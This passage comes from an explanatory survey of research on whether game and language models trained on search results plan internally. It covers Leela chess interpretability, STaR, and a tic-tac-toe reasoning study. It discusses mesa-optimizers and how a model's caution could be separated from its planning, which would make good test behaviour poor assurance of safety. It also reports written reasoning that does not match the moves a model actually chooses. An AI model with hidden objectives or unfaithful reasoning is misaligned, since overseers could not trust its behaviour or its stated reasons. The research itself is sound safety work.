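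Even with the guide off, every test still ran an ordinary search of 32 simulations and scored its most-visited move. This probably matters little in Go, because the raw network's total probability on correct tactical moves rose from 0.003 to 0.240. In Gomoku it rose only from 0.025 to 0.034, while correct defence nearly doubled. Li and colleagues think training in Gomoku changed the order of a few leading moves, and that the search amplified the small difference. Some of the Gomoku gain may therefore depend on keeping the search.

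### Familiar patterns and new ones

Using one set of trained Gomoku networks, Li and colleagues also tested whether what the networks had learned carried over to unfamiliar patterns. On new examples of familiar patterns, the network trained with the hard guide defended correctly in 47 of 271 positions (17.3 per cent), and the unguided network in none. On patterns whose structure had not appeared in training, such as rows with a gap or threats in a corner, the guided network defended correctly in 67 of 1,500 positions and the unguided network in 48, so the advantage of guided training shrank from 17.3 percentage points to 1.3.

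With the hard guide on, every network defended correctly in 1,461 of the same 1,500 positions. The guide applies a rule about rows and threats that works for both new and old arrangements, whereas the networks had evidently learned something closer to a collection of local shapes. In the road network, the guide's rule corresponds to recalculating a route after a closure, and the learned shapes correspond to stored entries for closures seen before.

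This is the clearest evidence so far that a distilled skill can fail outside familiar situations, but it comes from weak players. The Go networks trained on about 1,300 games, while AlphaGo Zero trained on millions, and the main results rest on three training runs, too few to estimate reliably how much the scores vary. The test on new shapes is even smaller. In that test, the unguided network's score on familiar patterns moved between 5.5 per cent and zero during training, so a difference of a few points means little. A larger network with more varied training might learn a broader rule. The experiment also removed a hand-written guide, so it doesn't measure what a network retains of the whole search.

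It is also unclear how the guide taught the network what it did, because it changed both the visit counts used as targets and, by altering the course of the games, the positions the network saw. Li and colleagues propose training four networks, one on each combination of guided or unguided positions with guided or unguided targets. A wider range of games should help if the narrowness came from the positions, but more games of the same kind probably wouldn't help if it came from the targets. The distinction also matters for amplification, where a model learns from a slow process's answers to whatever questions that process happened to receive.

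### What play can and cannot establish

Removing the search from a game-playing program shows which skills are in the network's weights. If the network alone still finds a mate in four, the ability to choose those moves must be in its weights. Go and chess networks keep a great deal of skill by this test. In positions like those they trained on, their moves usually serve the search's objective, though less reliably than the search's own moves do.

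The same tests are much weaker evidence of how a network arrives at its moves. Ruoss and colleagues argue that their network can't have memorized its answers, since fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. They conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method of estimating values can be distilled into a transformer. Their results show that the network approximates the values Stockfish produces, but a network can do this for a new position by combining thousands of familiar patterns, without following any line of play, and its moves would look the same.

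Researchers cannot use timing to tell whether a network of this kind plans, as they could with the two devices in the road network, because a single pass takes the same number of steps for a trivial position as for a difficult one. The decline in performance with distance to mate does not settle the question either. An internal search with limited depth would produce that decline, but so would a store of patterns if longer mates involve rarer or more complicated patterns.

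Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, partly because a deeper network can carry out more search steps in sequence. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with 2 layers, 40.5 with 4, 79.5 with 8, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. More layers clearly helped up to a point, but they also help a network recognize complicated patterns, so the improvement need not come from search.

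Failures are just as hard to interpret. The Gomoku networks' trouble with new shapes could mean that they never compute consequences, or that they compute them but evaluate the new shapes poorly. The chess network that wandered between winning plans may lack a lasting goal, but a planner would wander in the same way if its evaluation gave every winning move the same score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural evidence doesn't address what the networks represent internally.

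None of these experiments gave a network a new objective either. The aim was always to win, so a network that computes how to win and one that has learned what winning moves look like could pass and fail the same tests. In the road network, changing one stored travel time was enough to distinguish the planner from the table. The equivalent test for a chess network is to find where it represents a future move, alter that representation, and see whether its present move changes.

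## What has been found inside chess networks trained on search

Leela Chess Zero is a good subject for that test because its policy network learned from the visit counts of a tree search, the network can play without the search, and anyone can download its weights. Researchers have looked for representations of future moves inside the network, altered them, and checked whether it then played a different move.

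### What each network learned to copy

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a Leela network with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. The network learned from records of tree searches run by an earlier Leela model, so it is a straightforward case of distillation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network and found thousands of positions where a middle layer has the winning move but the network outputs a different one. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyzed a newer Leela network called BT4, which also comes from self-play with Monte Carlo tree search.

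Two other studies concern networks with different teachers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines Maia-3, which imitates human players and runs no search. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes image and video generators retrained to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard.

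| Network | Studied by | What it learned to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, 768 numbers per square | Jenner and colleagues; Sandmann and colleagues | Results of an earlier model's tree searches |
| Leela BT4, 1,024 numbers per square | Lin and colleagues | Results of self-play with tree search |
| Maia-3 | Litman | Moves of human players at a given rating |
| Image and video generators | Razlighi and colleagues | Solutions to Lichess puzzles |

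A human move reflects some planning, but also habit and error. A puzzle solution comes from computer analysis of a real game and gives the best line without rating the alternatives. Only the Leela results are direct evidence of what a network keeps from the tree search it was trained to imitate, and they may not hold for the network that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish, because Stockfish searches differently.

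### Three ways of looking inside

Leela's design makes it easier to inspect than most networks. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates all the lists. Information passes between squares through *attention heads*. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 24 heads in every layer, and each head has a 64 × 64 grid of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other square. The score of a move depends only on the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

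*Activation patching* tests whether a particular set of activations affects a network's output. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn removed. They then run it on the original again, but overwrite the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the output changes a lot, it depended on information in the overwritten activations.

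In *attention ablation*, researchers set one or more attention weights to zero, so that a head can no longer carry information from one square to another, and measure how much the probability of the right move falls.

*Probing* means training a simple model to predict something from the network's activations, such as the move the player will make next turn. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that the network uses it, so researchers combine probing with the other two methods.

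The studies report most effects as changes in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10 per cent probability, or the full network gave any of them less than 50 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one definite continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

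In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's moves separately. If the network looks ahead, its activations on the h4 square should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

For patching, Jenner and colleagues chose altered boards that spoiled the correct move for the full network but barely changed the small network's output. This directs the test at whatever the full network computes and the small one doesn't. The main results were:

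| Intervention or reading | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the third move's landing square at layer 10 | Log odds of the correct first move fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most important of the other squares |
| Cut one attention weight linking the third move's landing square to the first's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect |
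| Predict the third move with a probe | 92% correct | 15% with an untrained copy of the network |

The patching effect is equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever remaining square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding only the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

The attention result concerns one of about 1.5 million attention weights. It belongs to a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This fits the patching results, where the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

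Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, but left that square's connection to the rook's starting square intact. The network could then represent the rook's arrival but not, for example, the check it would give. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, this lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

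Together these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. If the network only matched stored patterns to the current board, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend so heavily on a square that matters two turns later, or on one connection running back from that square.

However, the effect sizes make the evidence look broader than it is. The selection favoured sacrifices, and in 83 per cent of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually capturing the piece. In the remaining puzzles, most effects were weaker, and cutting the one special attention weight had less effect than cutting all the others in its head. The squares of the opponent's reply were not especially important either, which is odd if the network plays through the line in order. Jenner and colleagues suggest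 that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

They also say that they studied look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. In the invented position from earlier, a network could reject the pawn capture by representing the dangerous reply, without following the safer move and comparing the two outcomes.

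### Solutions that the output drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether a network that looks ahead always acts on what it finds. They used the *logit lens*, which takes the activations after a given layer and feeds them to the policy output as if they were final. Leela rescales its activations inside every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues removed what the later layers would have added but kept the rescaling. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after each layer.

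Those intermediate policies play recognizable chess. In a tournament between them, the policy read out after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993. The rating was 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13, and 2,268 for the full network, which ends at layer 14. The preferred move can change several times between layers. In one puzzle, where the solution is to sacrifice a knight on g3, the knight move led after layer 6 with 27 per cent probability. A losing queen check overtook it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move led after layer 12. The sacrifice then recovered to 49 per cent after layer 13 and 88 per cent in the output.

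In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some layer but no longer does by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required that, after the correct first move is played, the full network gives each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50%. The network can therefore finish the line but fails to start it. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, so this failure is common among hard tactical positions.

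In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Most of the correct moves that the network drops are checks or captures, and in 68.3 per cent of cases it plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers find the right move by luck. They found much the same patterns as before, with somewhat smaller causal effects. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, and in 61.6 per cent this had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes predicted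 the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

This shows that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the solution in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested this more directly on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching detected look-ahead and the right move still led just before the last layer. Cutting the one attention weight knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them, against 5.8 per cent when they cut the largest of the head's other weights. Cutting a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depends on look-ahead, because the information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Many of the dropped solutions therefore depend on look-ahead, but in the rest, a pattern may have happened to favour the right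 move.

### What overrules the solution

In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final attention step, so the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must displace it.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used an old version of Stockfish that scores positions on concepts people can understand, such as king safety and threats against pieces. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

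They then tried to reverse that shift by *steering* the network, which means changing its activations as it runs. Using ordinary game positions rather than puzzles, they calculated which direction in the activations would make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and added a step in that direction after layer 13. The best setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

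This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failure, but weaker evidence that the steering uncovers an answer the network already had. The same setting also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles in which no layer had put the right move first, so part of its effect is a general push toward attacking moves, which puzzles tend to reward. The step was large, at half the average length of the activations it changed. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference and that Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

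In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate disagrees with its policy, giving the player a better chance of winning after the solution than after the move the network chooses. This comparison requires running the network again on the position after each move. At the puzzle position itself, the value estimate also fails to reflect the win. It gives the player a 21.6 per cent chance of winning on average, which rises to 75.6 per cent after the solution is played.

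A program that played out just those two moves and compared the results would therefore pick the right one almost every time. The network's single pass doesn't match even that small search. This probably helps explain why Leela's value-only player, which tries every legal move on a board before choosing, solved more puzzles than the policy alone.

The value estimate at the puzzle position is also consistent with the policy's own move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the values of the positions that follow, weighting each by the probability that the policy plays the move leading to it. This gave a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. An estimate based on the best move would have been far higher, so the value output seems to predict how the game would go for a player who usually misses the solution.

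### Whether the teacher was at fault

A network trained to imitate a search may fail because the search itself favoured the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues tested for this by running Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the solution 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have pushed the network strongly toward the right move.

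These puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network had to generalize from other positions, and in most of those a quiet, safe move is sensible. The last layer causes most of the loss in performance on these puzzles, but it also accounts for the final rise of almost 600 Elo points in the tournament. The preference for safe moves may therefore be part of what makes the network strong in ordinary games.

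The full Leela program's search evaluates the position after the sacrifice and corrects the network's low probability for it. A developer who removes the search loses this correction. With enough simulations, the program finds the solutions that the later layers dropped, although it needs more simulations than it would with the probabilities from layer 13. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer reduces the computation that the search needs.

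Distillation can thus give a student network both a way to compute the consequences of moves and heuristics that override the result. Arguments about imitators are mostly about whether a network plans or relies on heuristics, and this network does both. A tester who saw only its final moves would wrongly conclude that it can't find these sacrifices. Finding look-ahead inside the network also isn't enough to predict reliably what it will play.

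Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to plan without learning the limits on that planning. In Leela, caution and look-ahead seem separate enough that a single fixed intervention can weaken caution while look-ahead keeps working. Caution about sacrifices in chess is very different from a person's restraint about money or power, and Sandmann and colleagues do not compare the two. But if restraint in a more general imitator could be separated from planning in the same way, good behaviour in testing would give less assurance about how the system would behave after further training or deliberate tampering.

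Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks too, of different sizes and generations. Their causal tests cover only one.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues studied more directly how a network handles more than one candidate move. They approximated every layer of BT4 with a large set of simpler units, called *features*, of which only 30 of each type are active on a square at a time. Many features have meanings a chess player can recognize, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "my queen could give mate on this square". By switching features off and measuring the effect on a move's probability, they traced a *reasoning pathway* for that move, made up of the connected features that matter most to it.

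The main example is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture and 26.1 per cent for a different queen capture.

The pathway for the mating move makes sense as chess. Three features represent the support that White's bishop on d3 gives the queen on h7, and doubling the strength of the intervention that removes them cuts the move's probability to 0.7 per cent. Another feature marks the squares Black's rook defends. The rook doesn't defend h7, which is why the move is mate. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

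The network underrated the mating move for a less sensible reason: White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Without that pawn, the network gives the mating move 91.7 per cent, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. The evidence comes from one position, but this is a second Leela network in which defensive considerations suppress a winning attack.

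To see whether rival moves share their computation, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions, keeping the 100 most influential features of each. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, or 7.05 per cent of all the distinct features in them. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63 per cent. In those positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 per cent on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8 per cent.

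So BT4 processes several candidate moves in parallel, largely independently. This is one thing a search has to do, but a network that only recognized promising moves would do it too. Leela's policy output also encourages this separation, because it computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares. Only the last step combines the scores, using a fixed formula to turn them into probabilities.

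If each pathway looked ahead from its move and scored the outcome, the network would be performing a small search. Lin and colleagues report one case in which a pathway includes the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. They don't show that competing pathways generally each look ahead and score the outcome. Their replacement features also leave out part of what the original layers compute, and the missing part could include an interaction between candidate moves.

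### Networks that learned from people and puzzles

Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a weak or a strong player. Litman used this to study where in the network the extra skill at higher ratings comes from. He removed each of the 128 attention heads one at a time, recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated the average layer at which the heads mattered. He focused on forks, which in this study are moves that attack the king and queen at the same time.

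When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average layer moved deeper for every type of fork, by 0.88 of a layer for knights and 0.52 to 0.55 for pawns, bishops and rooks. The shift occurred at each of the 18 rating steps. Litman's other results count against interpreting this as stronger play looking further ahead. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper. In puzzles, the extra shift for the solution compared with the best alternative was about the same for a mate in one (0.15 of a layer) as for a mate in three (0.12), and it was close to zero for sacrifices. Deeper layers seem to contribute more specialized computation, which need not cover more future moves.

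Maia-3 uses one set of weights to imitate human players of very different strengths, and an input determines which of them it copies. How skilled an imitator of people appears may therefore depend on whom its users ask it to imitate.

Razlighi and colleagues used image and video diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The models learned to mark in blue the square a piece should leave and in red the square it should move to. They received neither the rules nor a list of legal moves. On 10,000 unseen puzzles, the image model chose the right move 56.0 per cent of the time, while copying the answer from the most similar training position succeeded 18.6 per cent of the time. On sacrifices, the video model scored 47.9 per cent and copying scored 16.4 per cent.

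In another test, single pieces were changed so that a different move became best. The image model found the new best move in 39.5 per cent of cases, compared with 6.7 per cent for copying, but still chose the old one in 35.3 per cent. The models have clearly learned more than a list of stored positions, but this result does not establish that they represent future moves, because a broad set of learned patterns could also respond to one changed piece.

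Two results resemble the Leela findings. After the first step of noise removal, several candidate moves often appear as faint overlapping marks. The strongest of these marks give the right move 62.5 per cent of the time, more often than the finished image does. Like Leela, the image model can contain a better answer than the one it gives, though here the cause is probably the randomness of sampling rather than a preference for safe play. Razlighi and colleagues also report that, for the same amount of training, learning to draw several future moves improved the choice of the next one, even when nobody used the later moves. This supports the idea that training a model to predict the future encourages useful internal features, though it doesn't identify them.

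### Whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimizer

A trained network counts as a mesa-optimizer only if it searches internally using an objective that it represents. Studies of chess networks have found parts of this. Jenner and colleagues found that a network's representation of a future move affects its choice of current move, and that some attention heads compute some of what the future move would achieve. Lin and colleagues found separate processing for competing candidate moves.

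These studies have not found the network comparing futures by an internal objective. The obvious candidate for that objective is the network's estimate of who will win, but none of the studies shows that the policy uses this estimate to choose moves. The forgotten puzzles suggest that it often doesn't, since the policy rejects moves that lead to positions the network rates much higher. The network can compute a forced mate and then play a quiet move, which it would not do if it consistently optimized for winning.

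The network might instead be optimizing for something slightly different from the search's objective, such as winning without taking risks. That would be a mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues worry about this kind of mismatch. But the concepts that Sandmann and colleagues measured describe the board immediately after a move. A network can prefer safer-looking boards without searching, so a habit that is useful on average explains the results with fewer assumptions.

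None of these findings meets the definition. Leela has learned to look ahead, which goes beyond pattern recognition, but it has not been shown to search. It may still do so, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line at a time and the methods of Lin and colleagues could have missed a comparison. The compression argument predicts that search will appear when it is the simplest way to fit the data. For these networks, it may have been simpler to follow one promising line and use learned heuristics for the rest.

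Sandmann and colleagues note that internal planning can arise without distillation, citing Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues' agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from rewards without giving it a search to imitate.

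An experiment could directly test whether Leela compares the outcomes of different moves. Researchers would need a position with two serious candidate moves and a look-ahead representation for each. They could then gradually worsen the outcome of the preferred line inside the network while leaving the other alone. If the network compares outcomes, its choice should switch when the first line becomes worse than the second, and changing the second line's value should move the switching point. The route planner behaves this way when someone alters a travel time. Testing for an objective would be harder, because researchers would first have to find a representation of winning that the policy depends on, then change it and see whether the network starts looking for moves that serve the new goal.

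## Language models trained on the results of search and long reasoning

With its search code switched off, Leela chooses a move in one pass through its network, so any search must happen inside the network. Language models are harder to classify because they generate each token in a separate pass, with the earlier tokens as input. A model can therefore search in its own text even if the surrounding code only prints the result.

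### Sampling solutions and keeping the good ones

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought expert iteration to language models. The method starts with a model trained on ordinary text, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. For each question, the model writes a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and then an answer. The program discards the rationales that end in wrong answers and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The new model then attempts the questions again.

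Questions that the model never gets right would otherwise contribute nothing to this loop. For those, the program gives the model the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. If the model succeeds, the program adds the reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

In AlphaZero, the search relies on the network's own estimates of positions. In STaR, the evaluation comes from an answer key, which the model doesn't have once it is in use. Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter approximates a policy gradient. For a question x with correct answer y, the gradient of the expected number of correct answers sums terms of the form:

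E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

Here r is the rationale, ŷ is the model's answer, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Discarding a wrong attempt amounts to multiplying its gradient by zero.

Each round of STaR's fine-tuning looks like plain imitation, but a good final result makes all the earlier outputs more likely, as in the original AlphaGo's policy-gradient training. STaR is therefore myopic only if the whole rationale and its answer count as a single output.

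The base model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6 per cent when prompted with examples of reasoning and 60.0 per cent after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR, it scored 72.5 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics, its score rose from 5.8 per cent with direct answers to 10.7 per cent with STaR.

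The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can pass. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions with five options each and guesses on the other 60, getting about 12 right. Of the 52 rationales that pass, those 12 (23 per cent) contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers after faulty arguments, including rationales that merely asserted the conclusion. Making the sampled attempts more varied produced more of these cases, and the resulting models were worse. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, says that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

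### Tree search over text

Later systems replaced single attempts with a full tree search. In the most direct adaptation of Monte Carlo tree search, a node is a partial solution and a move adds the next reasoning step. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, gives typical settings for mathematics of 16 to 128 simulations per problem and a depth of 8 to 20 steps. Some systems, such as ReST-MCTS*, train a separate model to score unfinished solutions. Others evaluate only finished solutions, for example by running a program against its tests.

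The same search can improve one answer while the model is in use or produce solutions for later training. Wei and colleagues stress that a reward used during search affects only the current problem, whereas a reward used in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and so affects later problems too.

They find that tree search works best where the final result can be reliably checked, as in mathematics and programming. Amplification has no such outside check on open-ended questions.

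*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) shows the loop in a small system with an almost perfect teacher, an exhaustive search that labelled the best moves in all 4,520 unfinished tic-tac-toe positions. Language models then learned by reinforcement, writing some reasoning and a move and earning reward for following the required format, making a legal move and choosing a best one. The strongest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, went from choosing a best move 8.0 per cent of the time to 75.6 per cent. Its accuracy was nearly the same on positions held out of training as on those it had trained on, so it had not just memorized the labels.

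### Whether a search still runs

Training of this kind can produce a model that answers at once or one that writes out reasoning first. STaR's models and the tic-tac-toe models write first. A short rationale usually follows one line of thought, which isn't a search, but a long one can propose several approaches, test them and go back. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the training loss for the STaR family, which in simplified form is:

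−log p(r, a | q)

The model learns to produce the rationale r along with the answer a to the question q, so it is trained on the recorded steps as well as the answer. A model that learns to answer directly is trained only on outputs, with the loss −log p(a | q).

If a model keeps writing out its reasoning in deployment, any planning in that text happens at run time, so finding it doesn't show what distillation put into the weights. Only a model that answers directly has had its search removed, as Leela has.

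In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) took several techniques that improve a language model's answers by calling it in stages, and trained the model to give the final result without the stages. The title uses psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). For several of the techniques, the trained model gave better direct answers than it had before training, and used less computation than the staged procedure. But the approach failed for chain-of-thought, the ordinary practice of writing out intermediate steps, according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*. So a model could learn to do without some kinds of deliberation but not the most general kind, at least when it trained only on the results.

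### Absorbing written steps into one pass

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied a more gradual method that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model first learns to write every step. Training then removes the steps a few at a time until only the answer is left.

The main task is to track a counter that wraps around. A counter of order 3 has the states 0, 1 and 2. It adds each input to its state and keeps the remainder after division by 3. If it starts at 1 and receives 2, 2 and 1, its states are 0, 2 and 0, and the answer is the final 0. Tsilivis and colleagues used sequences of 15 to 25 inputs, counters of many orders, and a task on rearrangements of three objects, in which the order of the inputs matters. They ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as a success if the network got more than 95 per cent of its answers right.

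Small four-layer transformers trained only on inputs and final answers failed. Those that wrote out all the intermediate states succeeded on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. Gradually removing the steps often produced networks that answered in one pass and still did very well on new sequences of the familiar kind. There were far too many possible sequences for memorization to explain this.

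Success on unfamiliar inputs was much rarer after training had removed the written steps. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed closely, it declined progressively as more steps were removed. The unfamiliar sequences came from a distribution with different input totals, which may explain the failures. With 25 random inputs of 0, 1 or 2, the total is nearly always between 13 and 37. A network that adds up all the inputs and then applies a learned rule for the remainder would hardly ever train on a total of 45, whereas a network that writes each state never has to handle a number larger than 4. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it agrees with their hypothesis that a shallow network has to take the remainder of many inputs together and learns to do so unreliably.

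The one-pass networks do not seem to have carried out the old steps internally, one layer after another. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, and 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had a layer for each of the 25 steps. Some networks with a single layer succeeded. A single layer cannot carry out a long series of consecutive steps, so those networks must have reached the answer another way. A counter, for example, can add its inputs in any order. Adding 25 inputs in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes five rounds instead of 25 steps.

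This result has limited bearing on search. Updating a counter is like following a line of chess moves that someone else has chosen, so the network never has to compare alternatives. Parts of a search can also run in parallel, as BT4's separate pathways for rival chess moves do. The lack of a step-by-step copy therefore doesn't rule out that a network compares options internally in some other way.

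Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that absorbing steps can produce an ability that is computationally hard to learn from answers alone. In their example, a network must determine whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a bit string is odd. The hard part is finding the positions, which a simplified one-layer network can do if it first trains on the running result after each one. As training removes these intermediate results, the network learns to give the correct answer in one pass for every possible input. The proof assumes that the part of the network that computes "odd or even" is fixed in advance, and Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason the network avoids the failures on unfamiliar inputs.

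For a safety design, the form of the training data therefore matters as well as the answers in it. A student model trained on a planner's recorded steps may acquire abilities that it would never acquire from the planner's conclusions alone.

In a further experiment, a single network was trained on examples with none, some or all of the intermediate steps, along with a hint about how long the answer should be. It learned both to answer immediately and to write out all the steps. Whether such a model reasons step by step in deployment can depend on the prompt.

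### Written plans and internal computation

The plan a model writes out may not show how it chooses. In one tic-tac-toe position, X can win by completing the middle row. The trained model chose the right square, but its written reasoning described a win along a diagonal where the opponent already had a piece.

In another, the model was playing O and wrote an explicit conditional plan: if it took a certain square, X would have to block in the centre, so the move would force a win. The board was:

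| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | X |
| Middle | X | X | empty |
| Bottom | empty | O | X |

Nagar and Tan note that the model also misstated the row contents and the number of pieces, yet chose an optimal move. The forced reply in the model's plan is impossible because X already holds the centre. X also threatens to complete a line on each of the two empty squares, so O loses whatever it does, and both legal moves count as optimal. The correct move is therefore no evidence of planning, and the text has the form of look-ahead but does not match the actual board.

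Nagar and Tan also trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe scores in the table range from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1. The "strategic situation" includes whether the player has a guaranteed win or must block.

| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves chosen | 8.0% | 75.6% |
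| Games forfeited by an illegal or unreadable move | 121 of 160 | 0 of 154 |
| Probe score: whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Probe score: stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Probe score: strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Play improved enormously, but the strategic information that the probes could recover stayed the same. The model chose corresponding moves on just 56.7 per cent of pairs of boards that differed only by rotation or reflection. Drawing the board with text characters instead of describing it in words cut the model's accuracy from 73 to 44 per cent. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt, not to reason strategically.

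That conclusion is plausible for this model but goes a little beyond what the probes showed. They measured broad categories that Nagar and Tan had chosen beforehand, in 11 of 28 layers. They didn't look for a representation of a particular future move, like the one Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that measuring at the end of the prompt would also miss computation the model does while writing its reasoning. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

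The study does establish that the model learned little of the method behind the exhaustive search that produced its training labels. The search tries every continuation on an exact board, but the model often chooses the same move while describing a board that doesn't match the actual one.

### Looking ahead to a rhyme

Better evidence of look-ahead in language models comes from poetry. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could prepare for the rhyme when it begins the second line, or write freely and look back at the first line's last word only on reaching the end.

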